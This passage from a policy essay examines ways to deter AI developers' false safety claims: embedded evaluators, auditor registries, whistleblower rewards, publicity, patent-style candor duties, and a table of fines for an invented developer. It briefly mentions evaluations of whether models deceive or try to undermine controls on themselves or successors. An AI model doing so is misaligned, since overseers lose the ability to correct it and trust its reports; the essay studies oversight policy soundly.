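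OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest and disputes. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publicly describe the agreed limits on their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception.

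Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of evaluators, because nobody had forced OpenAI to accept any.

Both companies still chose their own evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties. Gyges notes that an accountant with similar connections would normally have to step aside.

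A law could address developers' power to withdraw evaluators' access. A state office could assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and give them a legal right to see logs. Finding skilled evaluators with no friends in the industry would be harder, and independent evaluators are not much use if they can't run the tests properly. The office might have to accept some social ties, publish them and rotate the evaluators.

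California took a smaller step in September, when it passed one law on organizations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state has until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out audits that state law requires, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would have its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. A registry can exclude unqualified auditors, but neither the registry nor Illinois's yearly audits would by themselves stop a developer from picking the most lenient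 auditor available.

Evaluators also need to start work before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a false statement long before outsiders do. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

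Financial rewards seem to offset some of that risk. People who expose fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These rewards are especially relevant in health care, where so much of companies' income comes from public programs. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous cases, the standard objection to them.

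Suppose five people at Larkfield know about the 58, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 23%. If protection and a reward raise each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report rises to 67%, and the fine needed to deter the lie drops to about $134 million.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the engineer who ran the test but not the card's writer or an outside contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. "Illusion" may be too strong, since California's general employment law also protects employees who report a suspected breach of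 any statute to the authorities. The card's writer could probably rely on that law, but a contractor might not be able to.

A reward paid as a share of the penalty would also do little in California currently. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, but only in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million, and $1 million is the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. Even 30% of that maximum would be $300,000, which is less than many senior AI engineers earn in a year and would poorly compensate someone for ending their career.

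### Publicity

In 2009 the American workplace-safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a threshold, $40,000 in most regions. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below the threshold. These employers' violations were almost equally serious, so the cases differed mainly in whether OSHA issued a press release. After a release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations at their next inspections. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

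This evidence is strong, but it concerns a danger that people near the company cared about. Workers can leave a dangerous factory or bargain harder. Most of Larkfield's customers have no personal stake in its virus score, so publicity may raise R less for bioweapons claims than for reliability claims. It could still remind other developers that somebody is checking, which would raise the p they expect.

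AI has one encouraging example, a study of face-recognition errors on darker-skinned women that named three companies and helped to inspire model cards. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that all three had released new versions within seven months and greatly reduced those errors. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. The named companies weren't chosen at random, and their customers could easily switch to a more accurate service, but the speed of the response suggests that being named mattered.

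Publicity can also harm a company that did nothing wrong. Authorities can avoid most of that harm by announcing only completed findings, as British financial regulators usually did, but the announcement may then come too late, after the company has released two more models.

### Losing what the statement obtained

Patent law has the most drastic version of this remedy. Applicants to the American patent office face no opponent, and examiners have only a few working days for each application. Inventors and their lawyers therefore have a duty of candor. They must disclose any information they know to be important to whether the invention deserves a patent, including earlier inventions that count against it.

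If a court later finds that an applicant deliberately withheld or misstated such information, it can declare the whole patent unenforceable, including the parts the deception didn't affect. The owner then can't stop anyone from copying the invention. In the Larkfield model, this sets F equal to the patent's remaining value, so valuable patents automatically carry a large penalty.

The penalty was large enough to distort behavior on both sides. Companies accused of infringing patents alleged deception almost routinely, because proving it would destroy the patent. Applicants protected themselves by sending examiners huge numbers of barely relevant documents. In *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013) found that examiners rarely relied on applicants' documents when they rejected a claim, and mostly used documents they had found themselves. This may be because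 examiners were overloaded, or because lawyers write claims to avoid the documents they already know about.

In May 2011 the federal appeals court for patents narrowed the doctrine in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson*. An applicant for a patent on blood-sugar test strips had given the American and European patent offices conflicting accounts of an earlier patent, and had not shown the American office its European papers. The court decided that an accuser must prove that intent to deceive is the single most reasonable explanation of the evidence, and normally also that the office would have refused the patent had it known the truth. Courts could no longer let strong evidence that the information was important make up for weak evidence of intent. The court kept an exception for egregious misconduct, such as knowingly filing a false sworn statement, which counts as important even if the office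 would have granted the patent anyway.

The new test could still be met. In 2012 the trial judge applied it to the same patent and again found deception. Congress had also passed a law that, since September 2012, has let patent owners give the patent office information it missed and ask it to look again. If an owner does this before anyone sues or makes a detailed accusation, courts generally can't hold the patent unenforceable because of the earlier omission.

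For AI, the equivalent penalty would be to withdraw a model whose developer lied to get it released. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw models, but the American states have no permission to revoke because they don't grant any. The penalty would also weaken quickly, because a developer may replace a model within six months, whereas a patent lasts about 20 years. If a court took two years to reach a decision, nobody would still be using the model. A quick withdrawal, however, could disrupt hospitals and other customers who had done nothing wrong.

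The developer could lose a legal benefit instead. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose certifying developers' safety practices and linking certification to a cap on liability. They base this on the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which limits what American nuclear operators pay after an accident. A developer that made a false statement could lose the cap without anyone losing access to the model. The cap has a serious drawback because, as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, limiting what a company pays does not limit the damage.

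Patent law also has the weakness that worried Polinsky and Shavell, because applicants must disclose what they know but have no general duty to search for earlier inventions. An AI law that copied this duty of candor would also need a duty to test.

### What works only in combination

The table shows the fine that would deter Larkfield under different combinations. It uses the same invented figures as before, with an extra review cost C of $10 million and no reputational effect. The last row assumes officials give developers who report bad news a faster review, which halves the cost of delay without changing the required safeguards.

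| Remedies | Review catches the lie (d) | Later exposure (p) | Cost of honesty (G) | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | $100m | $450m |
| Independent evaluators | 80% | 20% | $100m | $300m |
| Scheduled look-back | 50% | 50% | $100m | $180m |
| Both | 80% | 50% | $100m | $120m |
| Both, with faster review for honest reports | 80% | 50% | $50m | $20m |

The combined remedies reduce the fine needed by more than 95%, to $20 million, which is still 20 times California's cap. Better checking can't fully replace a larger fine unless detection is nearly certain.

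Faster review also makes Larkfield willing to test. When the delay costs half as much, the expected cost of testing falls from $30 million to $15 million. The test is worth $20 million to the company, so Larkfield runs it even without a legal duty.

Several of the other remedies depend on one another more directly. A duty to correct false statements gives a developer a reason to stop looking for errors unless somebody else is scheduled to check. Offering whistleblowers a percentage of the fine gives them little incentive to report if the fine is small. Requiring an executive to sign a statement has little effect if nobody preserves the records that could prove it false. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed several dozen studies of measures against corporate crime in *What Works?* and found the clearest deterrent effect where authorities used several measures together. Those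 studies covered very different offences, so the result supports combining measures in general more than any particular combination for AI.

No later fine is needed once review catches about 91% of lies, but that calculation assumes that finding a lie during review delays the release. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop a release, though they can publish their findings within limits.
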